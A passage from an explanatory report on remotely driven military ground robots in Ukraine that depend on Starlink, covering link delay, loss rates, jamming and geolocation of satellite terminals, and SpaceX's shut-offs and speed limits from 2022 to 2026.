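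Rough ground probably keeps robots slow too, whatever the capacity of the link. Bidochko gives typical speeds of up to 15 kilometres an hour and describes robots struggling with shell craters, clay and ruins. Trips can be much slower than that. In March 2026, near Pokrovsk, a Bizon robot took 12 hours to fetch a casualty from 12 kilometres away and return, an average of 2 kilometres an hour.

### Measured delay

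Most of this evidence comes from soldiers and suppliers, but researchers have also measured Starlink's delay. For *Statistical Characterization and Prediction of E2E Latency over LEO Satellite Networks*, Casparsen, Jakobsen and colleagues (2026) sent a small packet every two milliseconds between a computer and a server, both at Aalborg University in Denmark. The packets went out through Starlink and came back over the internet, or made the same journey in reverse. Because both machines were in one place, the team could synchronise their clocks closely and time the uplink and downlink separately, which an ordinary round-trip test cannot do. They repeated the measurements on different days over several months.

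The delay stayed fairly steady for 15 seconds, jumped, and then settled at a different level for the next 15. To see the shape of the jumps, the team cut the record into 15-second pieces of 7,500 packets, subtracted each piece's average delay, and averaged the pieces together. At the start of a period, the delay rose to a peak 74 milliseconds above the mean and took about 140 milliseconds to come down. A smaller rise filled the last 75 milliseconds. The periods kept the same timing for months, which suggests that the network rearranges its connections on a fixed schedule. Figaro and colleagues recorded jumps about every 13 seconds from their drone, which are probably the same effect.

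These spikes are a minor nuisance to someone driving a robot. They take up 215 milliseconds of every 15 seconds, or 1.4 percent of the time, and at 10 kilometres an hour the robot moves only 20 centimetres during an extra 74 milliseconds of delay. The uplink is a bigger concern because it carries the video, and its delays varied more widely than the downlink's and had more extreme values.

Because the pattern is regular, the team could sample the start of a period and predict, to within 50 milliseconds, the delay that 99 percent of packets in that period would stay below. A remotely driven vehicle could use such a forecast to slow down, stop or switch to another link before a bad period. Casparsen and colleagues also cite research in which TCP, which resends lost data, was 46 percent less efficient on Starlink. This is another reason for robots to send live video over UDP.

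These results are a best case. The probes were tiny, and the team describes the measured delays as a lower bound for real applications, which also have to compress, send and decode video. The terminal also stood still, whereas a robot driving beside a tree line can lose its satellite, freezing the picture until the terminal finds another. If the robot's software keeps storing video during the gap, the operator receives the oldest frames first when the connection returns and may be steering by outdated video.

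### Driving on old pictures

If the picture on the operator's screen is two seconds old, a robot moving at 10 kilometres an hour (2.8 metres a second) is already 5.6 metres beyond the place shown. At 20 kilometres an hour it is 11.1 metres beyond. The table gives these distances and how far the robot travels between video frames. The last row is for 40 kilometres an hour, about the top speed of the Ark-1, a small attack robot.

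| Speed | Distance in one second | Distance in a two-second delay | Between frames, 10 per second | Between frames, 30 per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km/h | 2.8 m | 5.6 m | 28 cm | 9 cm |
| 20 km/h | 5.6 m | 11.1 m | 56 cm | 19 cm |
| 40 km/h | 11.1 m | 22.2 m | 1.1 m | 37 cm |

Delay does much more harm than a low frame rate. When the link's capacity falls, the robot's encoder can send fewer frames. At 10 kilometres an hour, even 10 frames a second gives the driver a new view every 28 centimetres, but a two-second delay at that frame rate puts the driver 20 frames behind.

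The operator's reaction time and the delay in the stop command add to the picture's age. If the operator takes one second to react and the command takes a tenth of a second to arrive, the robot travels for 3.1 seconds after its camera first captures a crater before it starts to brake. That is 8.6 metres at 10 kilometres an hour and 17.2 metres at 20. The driver has to recognise the crater from at least that far away, often at night and through a low camera with a coarse picture. Dovbenko's 20 kilometres an hour would therefore require a sharper picture, a shorter delay or both. Without them, the safe way to drive is to move a few metres, stop and wait for the video to catch up, unless the robot can cover short gaps on its own.

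### Crystal Arrow in the Latvian forest

NATO troops had the same trouble in May 2026, on ground with far more trees. Exercise Crystal Arrow ran from 5 to 15 May at the Sēlija training area in Latvia, with about 2,500 soldiers and 500 pieces of equipment, according to the Latvian National Armed Forces. It included trials for the alliance's Eastern Flank Deterrence Initiative, which envisages a border zone where only unmanned systems operate, according to Defense News' *NATO eastern deterrence strategy takes shape around ‘autonomous zone’* (2026).

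Accounts of the number of robots differ greatly. Breaking Defense's *Ukraine UGV ‘Simba’ rolls out of the shadows in NATO Baltic exercise* mentions hundreds of uncrewed platforms, which presumably includes aircraft. Developments Today, summarising another Breaking Defense report, gives a figure of hundreds of ground robots. The most specific count is much lower. Rozouvan (2026), in *Ukraine’s Ark Robotics UGV used in NATO's Crystal Arrow exercise*, reports that Latvia's 2nd Mechanised Infantry Battalion used seven ground robots from four manufacturers. The battalion's commander, Lieutenant Colonel Andris Brūveris, said that no other unit was using them.

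The battalion played the enemy against a sister battalion that had only aerial drones, and it pushed back that battalion's flanks. Brūveris particularly used the Ark-1, which weighs 12 kilograms and can carry a 15-kilogram anti-tank mine into a target. The robot scouted up to 15 kilometres away, even when the wind was too strong for aircraft. Its direct link reaches 500 metres where satellite positioning is unavailable. A company representative said his team could drive it around Latvia from Kyiv using Starlink.

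Dense woodland interfered with the control signals of the Starlink-equipped robots, so Brūveris had to plan his advance around tree cover, C4ISRNET (2026) reported from the exercise. His aerial drones had needed only suitable weather. Interference from trees will be more common in the Baltic region than in Ukraine, because forest covers about half of Latvia but only about 16 percent of Ukraine, according to Kikar HaShabbat's *נאט"ו בוחנת רובוטים קרקעיים סמוך לגבול רוסיה*, an Israeli report. A commander who keeps robots out of the woods also gives up concealment and makes their route easier to guess.

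The Latvian-made Natrix robot carries Starlink, a longer-range radio and a shorter-range one, and if one link drops out, the others serve as backups. Latvia's forces had only just begun using it, mainly to carry supplies and evacuate the wounded, according to Rozouvan's *Latvian Armed Forces using Natrix UGV since May 2026*. An anonymous National Guard soldier who operated the robot told Breaking Defense, as summarised by Developments Today, that a dense canopy could quickly degrade the Starlink connection or block the line of sight to the satellite. He also would not be comfortable with an American satellite system as the only link, because recent events had shown that such a system could disappear suddenly. Russian troops had lost their Starlink access only months before.

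Backup radios would help if the provider cut the service, but they are less certain to help where trees block the signal. Canadian soldiers at the exercise had similar trouble with the Raven-B, a small American drone, and one of them said the tall, dense trees had affected its signal.

The exercise was easier than operating at the front in several ways. Operators had two or three days of training with Ukrainian veterans and company staff beside them, and the maker of the Simba, a Ukrainian supply robot, said that its missions took place by day, whereas many in Ukraine happen at night. The maker also admitted that Starlink was tricky to rely on in the woods. But the commander and the companies described the connection problems only in general terms and did not report how many connections dropped or for how long.

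### How often missions fail

Estimates of how often trips fail range from about one in eight to nearly all. Eugene's guess, for missions with a link as bad as the one he described, was that "If they ran 100 missions like that, 95 would fail." A Ukrainian officer quoted by the Lowy Institute said that robots fail to reach their destination four times out of five in some conditions, and blamed Russian drones and rough terrain. In one rescue that Bidochko describes, Russian forces destroyed six robots before a seventh brought back a soldier who had been trapped for 33 days.

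Ordinary supply work seems to go better. According to Robot Today, a logistics robot makes seven or eight trips before it is hit or breaks down. If each trip carries the same risk, 13 or 14 percent of trips end in a loss. Some robots last much longer. The Simba's maker says one vehicle has covered more than 1,600 kilometres, which would be roughly 30 to 40 missions at the distances NATO reported for another Simba. However, the maker has an incentive to cite its longest-lasting vehicle.

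Late in 2025, the chief executive of Tencore, which makes the TerMIT, said that one brigade had reported losing two to five robots a day. The loss rate per trip depends on how many trips the brigade made. The 3rd Assault Brigade, one of the heaviest users, moved 300 tons by robot in January 2026, which takes about 1,500 trips at its maximum load of about 200 kilograms. Two to five losses a day would be 4 to 10 percent of that month's trips. The brigade in the Tencore report may have made far fewer trips, which would make its loss rate higher.

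Sources disagree about the main cause of losses. Russian drones destroy most of the Ukrainian ground robots that are lost, according to the Modern War Institute. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, calls communication "the most important and most difficult issue" in Euromaidan Press' *Problem with Ukraine’s 25,000 combat robots isn’t hardware*. He said that a robot without its control channel either stops or goes out of control, which leaves it exposed. Both explanations can apply to the same loss. If a robot loses its link beside a tree line and stops, and a drone destroys it ten minutes later, its unit will probably attribute the loss to the drone.

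A poor link can also increase losses to drones, even if it never drops, because it slows the robot down. Suppose drones destroy 30 percent of the robots in the contested zone each hour. At 20 kilometres an hour, a robot crosses the 20 kilometres in one hour and has a 70 percent chance of surviving. At 10 kilometres an hour, it needs two hours, and its chance of surviving falls to 0.7 × 0.7, or 49 percent.

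Breakdowns also make it harder to tell whether a lost link has stopped a robot. In Euromaidan Press' *“Future of war” meets Ukraine’s black soil*, Nazar, who commands a ground robot unit in Ukraine's 108th Separate Assault Battalion, said that many models fail on their first combat use, and cited overheating electronics and weak components. A dead battery and a dead terminal look much the same to a distant operator because both freeze the screen. Operators can sometimes find the cause by using a drone to look at the robot or by recovering it. The 92nd Brigade fitted a TerMIT with a hook to tow stranded robots home, and Eugene said that the cause was sometimes just a cable or debris caught in the tracks.

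Even when a robot is recovered, the order of events may be hard to establish. During the 12-hour Bizon evacuation near Pokrovsk, an FPV drone hit the robot and the crew briefly lost communications, but it is unclear from Bidochko's account whether the hit caused the outage. Ukraine's mission log leaves out robots that never arrived, so it cannot be used to count how many were lost because the link failed. That would take a record of every robot that set out, when its link last worked, and what happened to it afterwards.

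## Jamming and locating a satellite link

Trees and crowded satellites can interrupt a robot's link, and an enemy can also jam it at either end. The downlink carries the operator's commands from satellite to terminal, and the uplink carries the robot's video from terminal to satellite. Losing either one probably ends the whole connection within moments, because the terminal and satellite constantly exchange timing information.

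### Two places to jam

The Space Review describes downlink jamming as interference with user terminals within a local area. A jammer 5.5 kilometres from a terminal is 100 times closer than a satellite 550 kilometres up, so at equal radiated power its signal arrives 10,000 times stronger. But the satellite concentrates its power into a beam, the terminal's panel picks up little from near the horizon, and a hill or a wood can block the jammer completely. A ground jammer therefore affects only the terminals close to it. A jammer flying above the terminals can avoid most of these obstacles.

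Uplink jamming targets the satellite's receiver. The jammer and the robot are almost equally far from the satellite, so the jammer has no advantage from being closer. It needs much more power than the robot's terminal, or a dish that focuses its power better, and the dish must track a fast-moving satellite. But it can block every terminal that depends on the same receiver and frequencies, and a hill between the jammer and the robot does not protect the link.

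The satellite can resist jamming by making its antenna less sensitive in the jammer's direction, which engineers call placing a null. This fails when a terminal lies in nearly the same direction. From 550 kilometres up, two points 5 kilometres apart on the ground are half a degree apart, about the width of the full Moon seen from Earth.

*Distributed Uplink Anti-Jamming in LEO Mega-Constellations via Game-Theoretic Beamforming* (Jia, Ying and colleagues, 2026) simulated four dish jammers in a ring around one ground terminal, all aimed at a satellite overhead. The satellite could null the jammers with little loss when the ring was wide, but the link became effectively unusable when the ring shrank to about 5 kilometres.

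The researchers then simulated a terminal linked to several satellites, using real Starlink orbits and a single jammer 1 kilometre away. Their parameter list gives the jammer a hundred times the terminal's power, though the text says ten times in one place. With one satellite, the link carried almost nothing. With three satellites pooling their received signals, it carried over 7.5 bits per second per hertz of bandwidth in more than half of the cases, because the jammer's dish could aim at only one of them. A jammer able to aim at several satellites did more damage, but when it was 7 kilometres away, five satellites still kept the link above 1 bit per second per hertz in about three-quarters of cases. At the simulated bandwidth, 1 bit per second per hertz is 100 megabits per second, which is ample for a robot's video.

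The simulation's assumptions favoured the defence, however. The terminal transmitted with 100 watts, while a Starlink Mini draws 25 to 40 watts in total. The satellites also combined their signals without timing errors, which the team left for future work. The defence is a possible one, and Starlink is not known to use it.

### Kharkiv, 2024

Russia reportedly had some success against Starlink early in the invasion, until SpaceX changed its software. The first widespread disruption came in May 2024, as Russian troops attacked north of Kharkiv. *Russia, in New Push, Increasingly Disrupts Ukraine's Starlink Service* (Mozur and Satariano, 2024) quotes the deputy commander of a drone battalion in Ukraine's 92nd Assault Brigade, who said the service "just shut down" the day before the attack and became extremely slow. Soldiers sent text messages instead, but these also arrived late. The Washington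 Post, as summarised by the Kyiv Independent, reported that the terminals of the 125th Territorial Defence Brigade stopped working completely, the first such case since 2022.

The cause of the outage is uncertain. Fedorov blamed new and more advanced Russian technology but gave no details. Experts whom Mozur and Satariano consulted about outages over the previous year suggested precise, powerful jammers or drones that interfered with the terminals' GPS. Heavy use and SpaceX's restrictions on Russian users could also slow the service. The timing suggests that jamming was at least partly responsible, and the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment* (2024) suggested that Russia might have saved a new method for the start of the offensive.

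Ukrainian soldiers tried putting terminals in holes and covering them with metal mesh. A hole can block interference that arrives along the ground, but it does nothing against a jammer aimed at the satellite and cannot protect a moving robot. Infozahyst, a Ukrainian electronic warfare company, doubted that these measures worked at all.

### Volna Kupol Garant

The best-documented Starlink jammer is the Volna Kupol Garant ("Wave Dome Guarantor"), made by a company in Simferopol, Russian-occupied Crimea. Most public information about it comes from Beskrestnov, the Ukrainian defence adviser. He says that Ukrainian forces quickly found and destroyed a Starlink jammer near Kharkiv in 2024, and that Russia did not try again on a large scale until 2026, when Ukrainian drones controlled through Starlink began hitting supply roads far behind the front. Inside GNSS's *Can Russia’s Guarantor Jamming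 System Defeat the Starlink Mega-constellation?* identifies the Kharkiv jammer as an early Guarantor.

The system attacks the uplink. Starlink terminals transmit between 14 and 14.5 gigahertz, in eight channels of 62.5 megahertz each, and the Guarantor points dishes at a passing satellite to fill those channels with noise. Accounts agree on six trailers but not on the number of dishes:

- **Six:** Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s newest drones don’t need Starlink* describes one dish on each trailer, but also cites Beskrestnov's figure of eight.
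- **Eight:** Inside GNSS counts one dish per channel, on trailers that can each hold two.
- **Twelve:** Defence Blog's *Ukraine hunts down Russian jammers targeting Starlink satellites* counts two on every trailer.

Six dishes with one channel each would leave a quarter of the band clear. Twelve would leave four spare.

Beskrestnov put the price at $1.5 million and the area covered at about 20 square kilometres, a circle with a radius of 2.5 kilometres. In November he gave about 25 square kilometres, which adds only 300 metres to the radius. Many outlets repeat these figures, but they all trace back to him, so the repetition is not independent confirmation. At 20 square kilometres each, several devices would cover a town, not the "entire region" that a Russian defence-industry source told TASS they could "close off".

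A Starlink terminal with a laptop-sized panel reaches the satellites with a few tens of watts, so a focused dish with far more power should be able to reach them too. Thomas Withington, an analyst at the Royal United Services Institute in London, told The Insider that he doubted the jammer could affect satellites at all, because its signal would be too weak after travelling about a thousand kilometres. Starlink satellites are at little more than half that height. It is less clear whether one Guarantor can keep up as terminals switch between satellites, and Inside GNSS leaves that question open.

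The best evidence that the jammer works comes from Ukrainian soldiers, who had little reason to exaggerate the effect of a Russian weapon. Drone crews described the interference to Reuters, and one commander said that Starlink drones "flew without problems" as soon as his regiment had struck a Guarantor. Soldiers also told the Spanish newspaper El Mundo that such systems reduce Starlink's effectiveness. However, all these accounts concern aircraft, and none gives the number of ground robots lost to the system.

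### Hunting the jammers

A jammer that blocks a satellite link also reveals its own position. Bendett, the analyst who had questioned the Uran-9 figures, told The Insider that the Guarantor's signal makes it a "powerful beacon" that an enemy can detect and track. On 14 June 2026, Ukraine's 422nd Unmanned Systems Regiment and the security service's special operations centre destroyed a Guarantor complex, the first destroyed that year. UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s Starlink Jammer Gets Hunted Down by Ukraine’s Drone Regiment, Video* describes footage of six vehicles, with a reconnaissance drone apparently guiding the strike. By July, Ukraine had destroyed two of the ten complexes it knew of, one of them within hours of finding it.

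Emissions narrow the search, but crews still have to recognise the target, so Russia has begun disguising it. Beskrestnov said in November that the system no longer looked like six trailers side by side (Mukhina, 2026). According to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua, he said Russian crews now hid the antennas among parked lorries, on small, scattered car trailers, or under plastic roofs that resemble greenhouses. The antennas still need a clear view straight up, which rules out much ordinary cover.

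Beskrestnov also said that the systems protected almost all important sites in Crimea and were appearing more often along the front. Their spread along the front matters more for ground robots, which mostly work within about 20 kilometres of it. On the night of 8 to 9 November, Ukrainian forces hit another satellite jamming station near Sartana, in occupied Donetsk Oblast, according to a General Staff statement reported in the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine strikes Russian satellite communications jamming station, General Staff says* (2026).

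### Jamming a whole region

Chinese researchers have studied what it would take to jam Starlink over an area the size of Taiwan (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *Simulation research of distributed jamming against mega-constellation downlink communication transmissions*). They targeted the downlink with simulated airborne jammers, against which a terminal's upward-facing panel offers less protection. According to Pearls and Irritations' *Silencing Starlink over Taiwan would be a massive military challenge*, the team took 12 hours of real satellite positions over eastern China and placed a grid of jammers 20 kilometres up, five to nine kilometres apart. They then calculated where a terminal on the ground would lose a usable signal.

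In the best case, with 400-watt jammers and narrow beams, each jammer suppressed an average of 38.5 square kilometres. At that average, covering Taiwan's 36,000 square kilometres would take 935 jammers, or about 2,000 with a cheaper, weaker transmitter.

Both numbers are probably too low. Simple division assumes that the jammed patches fit together without gaps or overlaps, and the count doesn't allow for spares or mountains. The team also lacked measurements of how a real terminal receives signals from different directions and how much interference it tolerates, and called the results preliminary. An air force would have to keep about a thousand aircraft in place over hostile territory, which would require air superiority, according to The Maritime Executive.

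### What a terminal gives away

An enemy might find a robot's terminal by its transmissions, as Ukraine finds jammers, but the terminal is a much fainter target. Its beam points at the sky, which makes the signal harder to detect from the ground, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russians deploy massive, $1.5M Starlink jammers, Ukrainians are blowing them up* (2026). A conventional robot radio must send its signal along the ground towards the operator, and often towards the enemy as well.

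A terminal is more exposed to detection from above than from the ground. *Don't Shoot the Messenger* (Koisser, Chilese and colleagues, Technical University of Darmstadt, 2023) warns that other satellites can pick up a terminal's signal and locate its source. One method compares the times at which the signal reaches different satellites. Radio travels 300 metres in a microsecond, so if one satellite receives the signal ten microseconds before another, the terminal is three kilometres closer to the first. That places the terminal somewhere on a curve across the ground. A third satellite gives a second curve, which crosses the first at the terminal.

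The listening satellites first have to detect the signal. A beam five degrees wide is only about 48 kilometres across at Starlink's height, so most satellites would receive only what leaks from the beam's sides. *Anti-Localization Uplink Communications in Satellite-Terrestrial Systems* (2026) considers the more dangerous case of hostile satellites that share an orbit with the friendly one. Locating strong transmitters from orbit is already an established line of research. Clements, Ellis and Humphreys published a method in 2023 for finding GPS jammers on the ground with two low-orbit satellites.

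Koisser and colleagues propose hiding users by sending their data over long-range radio to another terminal some distance away. A ground robot using this method would again need the radio link that the satellite terminal replaced.

Heat is a cruder clue to a terminal's location. Nearly all the power that a Starlink Mini uses ends up as heat in a flat panel facing the sky. In still air, that could make the panel ten degrees or more warmer than its surroundings, enough for a drone's thermal camera to notice at close range. But a loaded robot's motors probably give off several times as much heat while driving, so the terminal adds little except when the robot is parked. The papers on locating terminals analyse a threat without documenting any case of an enemy finding a robot through its satellite signal. Russian drones already find robots by watching the routes they use.

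### Jammed and false GPS

A Starlink terminal uses GPS to help locate the satellites it must aim at. GPS is much easier to disrupt than Starlink itself. GPS satellites orbit at about 20,200 kilometres, 37 times as high as Starlink's, and at equal radiated power that distance alone makes their signals about 1,350 times weaker. GPS receivers also usually pick up signals from the whole sky, so they lack the protection of a narrow beam. Jamming leaves the receiver without a position. Spoofing sends it imitation signals, so that it calculates a wrong position or time and may not detect the error.

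A terminal can still aim its beam despite a fairly large position error. If false signals shift its apparent position by 10 kilometres, a satellite overhead appears to move by about one degree, which is well inside the beam. The satellite would reach the beam's edge with a position error of about 24 kilometres, or a clock error of about three seconds, in which time the satellite moves 23 kilometres. Timing may be more vulnerable than aiming, because the network has to fit many terminals' transmissions together. False signals could also make the terminal appear to be in an area where the provider does not offer service.

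The robot's own navigation may also use GPS. An operator with good video can steer by landmarks and ignore a wrong position on the map, though this is harder at night in a field of craters. Software following a stored route can't detect a wrong position unless it also uses cameras or other sensors. Without GPS, a robot can estimate its position from its wheels and motion sensors, but the errors accumulate. A one-degree heading error puts it 87 metres off course after 5 kilometres. If an enemy jams GPS and the satellite link together, the robot loses its GPS position when it most needs one, because the operator can no longer steer it by video.

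A receiver could calculate its position from Starlink's signals by timing their journey from enough satellites and converting the times into distances. *Toward Pseudorange-Based PNT with Starlink* (2026) explores combining these signals with satellite navigation. They are stronger and higher in frequency than GPS signals, so they would be harder to jam. But the paper also cites an April 2026 article in Inside GNSS reporting that Starlink was ending users' access to location data, so a robot's designers cannot count on the provider to supply a position.

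### What each kind of interference costs

Cheap jammers are much less effective against a satellite link, because many front-line jammers work at the frequencies of ordinary drone radios, well below Starlink's. To jam a Starlink terminal, a unit needs equipment built for Starlink's band. If it is jamming from the ground, it must also either get close to the robot or use a powerful uplink jammer that tracks the satellites. A small, cheap transmitter can still disrupt GPS over a wide area.

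Uplink jamming could cut off the robot, the drone watching its route and the command post all at once, because every Starlink terminal inside a Guarantor's circle uses the same band. Radio links on different frequencies rarely fail together. Ground robots are also slow to leave the circle. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour crosses its 5-kilometre width in three minutes, while a robot at 10 kilometres an hour takes half an hour, if it can keep moving at all. Withington's advice to "just fly around the jammer" is little help to a ground robot, because following the edge of the circle makes the trip 7.9 kilometres instead of 5, and mines or mud may close that route.

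At $1.5 million, one Guarantor costs as much as 125 basic TerMIT robots or about 2,500 Starlink Minis. Covering a strip 20 kilometres deep along 1,000 kilometres of front would take a thousand systems and $1.5 billion, even if their coverage did not overlap. Russia could afford this, but it would also have to replace the jammers that Ukrainian drones destroyed. Small armies and insurgent groups could not afford so many, though some could afford a few. TASS reported in September that Russia had begun mass production, and its source hinted at sales abroad, which Bendett called concerning. A buyer with two or three systems could place them at a bridge or a narrow valley that every robot has to cross.

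## Who can switch the satellite link off

A jammer has to be close to the robot or aimed at its satellite, but the company that runs the satellites can cut the link from anywhere, because a terminal can send nothing until the company's network accepts it. SpaceX decides where its service works, which terminals may use it and how fast they may move, and it can change these settings remotely. It has used all three controls in Ukraine, sometimes at Ukraine's request and sometimes against Ukraine's wishes. A software fault has also cut the service worldwide once.

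### Area, account and speed

Starlink's satellites aim their beams at cells on the ground roughly 20 kilometres across, so SpaceX can leave a cell without service. It can also refuse service to a terminal whose GPS position is outside the permitted area. LB.ua reported that in October 2026 Ukraine had service only on its own territory, including Crimea and the other regions that Russia occupies. Ukraine wanted to use Starlink to steer drones in attacks on missile launchers up to 200 kilometres inside Russia. This would need Musk's approval, according to The Irish Times' *Ukraine seeks Musk's go-ahead to use Starlink-equipped drones inside Russia* (2026). LB.ua reported that President Trump did not support the request.

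SpaceX can also identify each terminal and the account that pays for it. Since February 2026, only registered terminals have worked in Ukrainian-controlled territory. hromadske's *Ukraine to create Starlink 'white list' via ASCs, Diia and DELTA system* reports that owners can register at public service centres, businesses through the government's Diia portal, and soldiers through Delta, the system in which they also log robot missions. Ukraine decides who is on the list, and SpaceX's network blocks everyone else.

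A terminal's successive positions reveal its speed. At 161 kilometres an hour it moves 447 metres in ten seconds, while a robot at 10 kilometres an hour moves 28 metres. Accounts of the speed limit on ordinary Starlink terminals in Ukraine differ. CBS News' *Elon Musk's Starlink and Starshield, and what they mean to Ukraine* gives 70 kilometres an hour, while TechRadar's *Ukraine launches even more Starlink drones despite a 100mph limit* (2026) says that a terminal reboots after two minutes above 90. The Greek site ot.gr, which carried an investigation by the Ukrainian defence outlet Oboronka, gives 72 and adds that in practice terminals cut out between 60 and 90.

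Starshield accounts were exempt from that limit. Volodymyr Stepanets, who founded a Ukrainian community of Starlink users, told Oboronka that for the user, Starshield is just a subscription without a speed limit.

Of these settings, speed matters least to a ground robot. A block by area or by account would stop it however slowly it moved.

### Crimea, Kherson and an unpaid bill, 2022

In September 2022 Ukraine planned to attack Russia's Black Sea Fleet at Sevastopol in Crimea with uncrewed boats full of explosives. Musk refused a Ukrainian request to activate Starlink in the area. Hindustan Times' *Is US limiting Starlink in Ukraine?* says the Russian ambassador in Washington had personally warned Musk that an attack on Crimea could lead to nuclear war. Musk later wrote that agreeing would have made SpaceX "explicitly complicit in a major act of war and conflict escalation".

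Accounts differ on whether Musk declined to switch on a service or switched off one that was working. Walter Isaacson wrote in his 2023 biography of Musk that Musk had told engineers to turn off coverage near the Crimean coast. Isaacson then corrected this, explaining that the Ukrainians had wrongly believed the coverage reached Crimea. Oboronka still says Musk deactivated terminals during Ukrainian operations in 2022 and 2023. The distinction matters for judging Musk, but the boats lost their link either way and, in Isaacson's account, washed ashore.

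A second case, if the reporting is right, was clearly a shut-off. In July 2025 Reuters reported that Musk had ordered engineers to cut coverage in parts of southern Ukraine, including Kherson, in late September 2022, while Ukrainian troops were retaking the region. RUSI's *Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service in Ukraine* (2025) records the story, in which one of the institute's researchers commented on sea drones' use of Starlink. Reuters' sources said that SpaceX staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals, that surveillance drones lost their connection and that artillery units struggled to aim. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. The sources were anonymous and spoke almost three years later, though the number of terminals they gave suggests that somebody saw the order carried out.

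The third interruption was over money, and nobody seems to have acted out of hostility to Ukraine. On 24 October 2022, 1,300 terminals that Ukraine had bought from a British company that March began to lose service, according to a CNN report relayed in Зеркало.az's *Илон Маск отключил украинским военным связь на 1300 терминалах Starlink*. SpaceX charged $2,500 a month for each terminal, or $3.25 million a month in all. By September the bill had reached almost $20 million, which the military could not pay. One of CNN's two sources called the loss a "huge problem" for the troops.

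Few ground robots carried satellite terminals in 2022, so as far as is known, none of this stopped one. But Ukrainian commanders learned from it early on that the service could end for reasons unrelated to the enemy.

### The worldwide outage of July 2025

Late in the evening of 24 July 2025, Ukrainian time, the whole Starlink network failed for about two and a half hours. Michael Nicolls, SpaceX's vice-president of Starlink engineering, said the same day that internal software services running the core of the network had failed. According to Reuters, Robert Brovdi, the commander of Ukraine's drone forces, wrote on Telegram that Starlink was down along the entire front and that crews were flying combat missions without video feeds and using strike drones for reconnaissance. He said service returned shortly after one in the morning.

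Those reports concern drones and command posts, and nobody seems to have counted the ground robots that the outage stranded. If Russian drones destroyed 30 percent of the remaining robots in the contested zone each hour, only 41 percent of those stranded there on supply trips throughout the 2.5-hour outage would survive (0.7 to the power 2.5). A spare Starlink terminal would not have helped, because the fault was in the network that both terminals depended on.

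The accidental Starlink outage affected everybody, and a named engineer gave the cause within hours, which also makes it a useful comparison for what came later.

### Russia loses access, February 2026

The next interruption was deliberate and came at Ukraine's request. In late 2025 Rubikon, a special unit of the Russian Defence Ministry, began attacking moving vehicles on the Pokrovsk–Dnipro highway with drones that it guided by video over Starlink, according to Meduza's *How Ukraine's military uses Starlink* (2026). The road was Ukraine's main supply route in the western Donbas. Fedorov, the defence minister, asked Musk for help.

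Digital State UA's *Ukraine is Securing Starlink Access*, a government account, says the ministry contacted SpaceX within hours of the first reports that Russian drones were using Starlink over Ukrainian cities. The speed limit followed within a week, as a stopgap against drones. The white list then shut out every unregistered terminal, moving or not. Musk confirmed that SpaceX was restricting Russian access.

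Ukrainian officials said the cut-off had a dramatic effect. Fedorov said that the number of Russian video streams had fallen elevenfold (Ukrinform's *DM Fedorov*). The military's Joint Forces Group said that Russian assault groups near Kupiansk were fighting only to survive, though Khomenko, in *Starlink Blackouts Disrupt Russian Frontline Operations, Ukraine Says*, notes that bad weather was also hampering them. The US Defense Intelligence Agency, a more detached source, told Congress that the loss of thousands of terminals had "temporarily yet significantly degraded" Russian operations. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Recaptures 400 Sq Km of Territory* (2026) links the cut-off to a Ukrainian offensive that retook about 400 square kilometres. It surely helped that offensive, but how much of the ground Ukraine retook because of it is unknown.

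There is less evidence on ground robots, and it comes mainly from the Signum battalion commander's remark in a live stream on 10 March about soldiers accompanying Russian robots. The Ukrainian military outlet ARMYinform, as relayed by Euromaidan Press, attributed this to the loss of Starlink and said the soldiers used handheld consoles. If so, the white list must have caused the loss, because the speed limit could not have affected a robot moving at walking pace.

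A soldier steering that way is exposed to the drones that the robot was supposed to face alone. The Signum commander called this a "significant inconvenience" for the Russians, which seems an understatement. But the commander didn't say how many robots had escorts before February, and many may already have needed them.

Russia looked for ways around the block. Ukraine's security service warned citizens by text message that Russian agents were recruiting locals to register terminals for them, and that helping was a crime (The Record's *Starlink restrictions hit Russian forces as Moscow seeks workarounds*). According to Ukrinform's *Russia Scrambles to Restore Connectivity as Starlink Restrictions Disrupt Battlefield C2*, these efforts had achieved little.

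The measures also hurt Ukraine. Some units lost drones because nobody had told them about the new speed limit. Stepanets said that, for technical reasons, SpaceX could not lift the limit for white-listed terminals alone. Ordinary Starlink therefore remained useful mainly for ground robots and slow bomber drones carrying supplies, and units with faster drones moved to Starshield accounts. As a result, Starshield, which Ukrainian commanders had used mostly for secure communications since 2024, was used to control much of the country's strike force.

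### The Starshield speed limits, from October 2026

On the night of 13 to 14 October 2026, Starshield terminals in Ukraine began, without warning, to lose their connection when they moved fast. One drone crew told Oboronka that it first blamed the weather, because its ordinary Starlink terminal was working normally.

Reports differ on the speed at which the connection drops. Beskrestnov, the defence adviser, gave 100 miles an hour (161 km/h). LB.ua reported that units were losing the connection at speeds from about 72 to 161 km/h. Meduza says that the threshold fell to between 60 and 80 km/h on the second day and then rose again. Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026) reports that the low thresholds came first and that SpaceX raised them to 160 km/h on 15 October. Ukraine's 7th Rapid Response Corps described gaps of 10 to 20 seconds at 110 to 120 km/h.

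Some of this scatter may come from crews misjudging their speed. But 72 is also Oboronka's figure for the ordinary Starlink limit, so the Starshield accounts may have lost their exemption for a time before somebody set a separate limit of 100 miles an hour.

The effect on fast drones was severe. Crews lost aircraft worth millions of dollars, and Ukrainian strikes on Russian supply lines fell to between a third and a half of their previous level within three days, according to Unmanned Systems Forces data cited by Oboronka. Interceptor drones could no longer catch Russia's jet-powered attack drones.

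Who gave the order is still in dispute. *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026), a Reuters report published in The Straits Times, cites two US officials and a Western official who said Defense Department leaders had received a message that the service for Ukraine's military needed to be slowed. They did not say who in the White House had decided this. A senior US official replied, "No such request was ever made by the president." That denial covers only the president, and the White House did not answer when Reuters asked about other officials.

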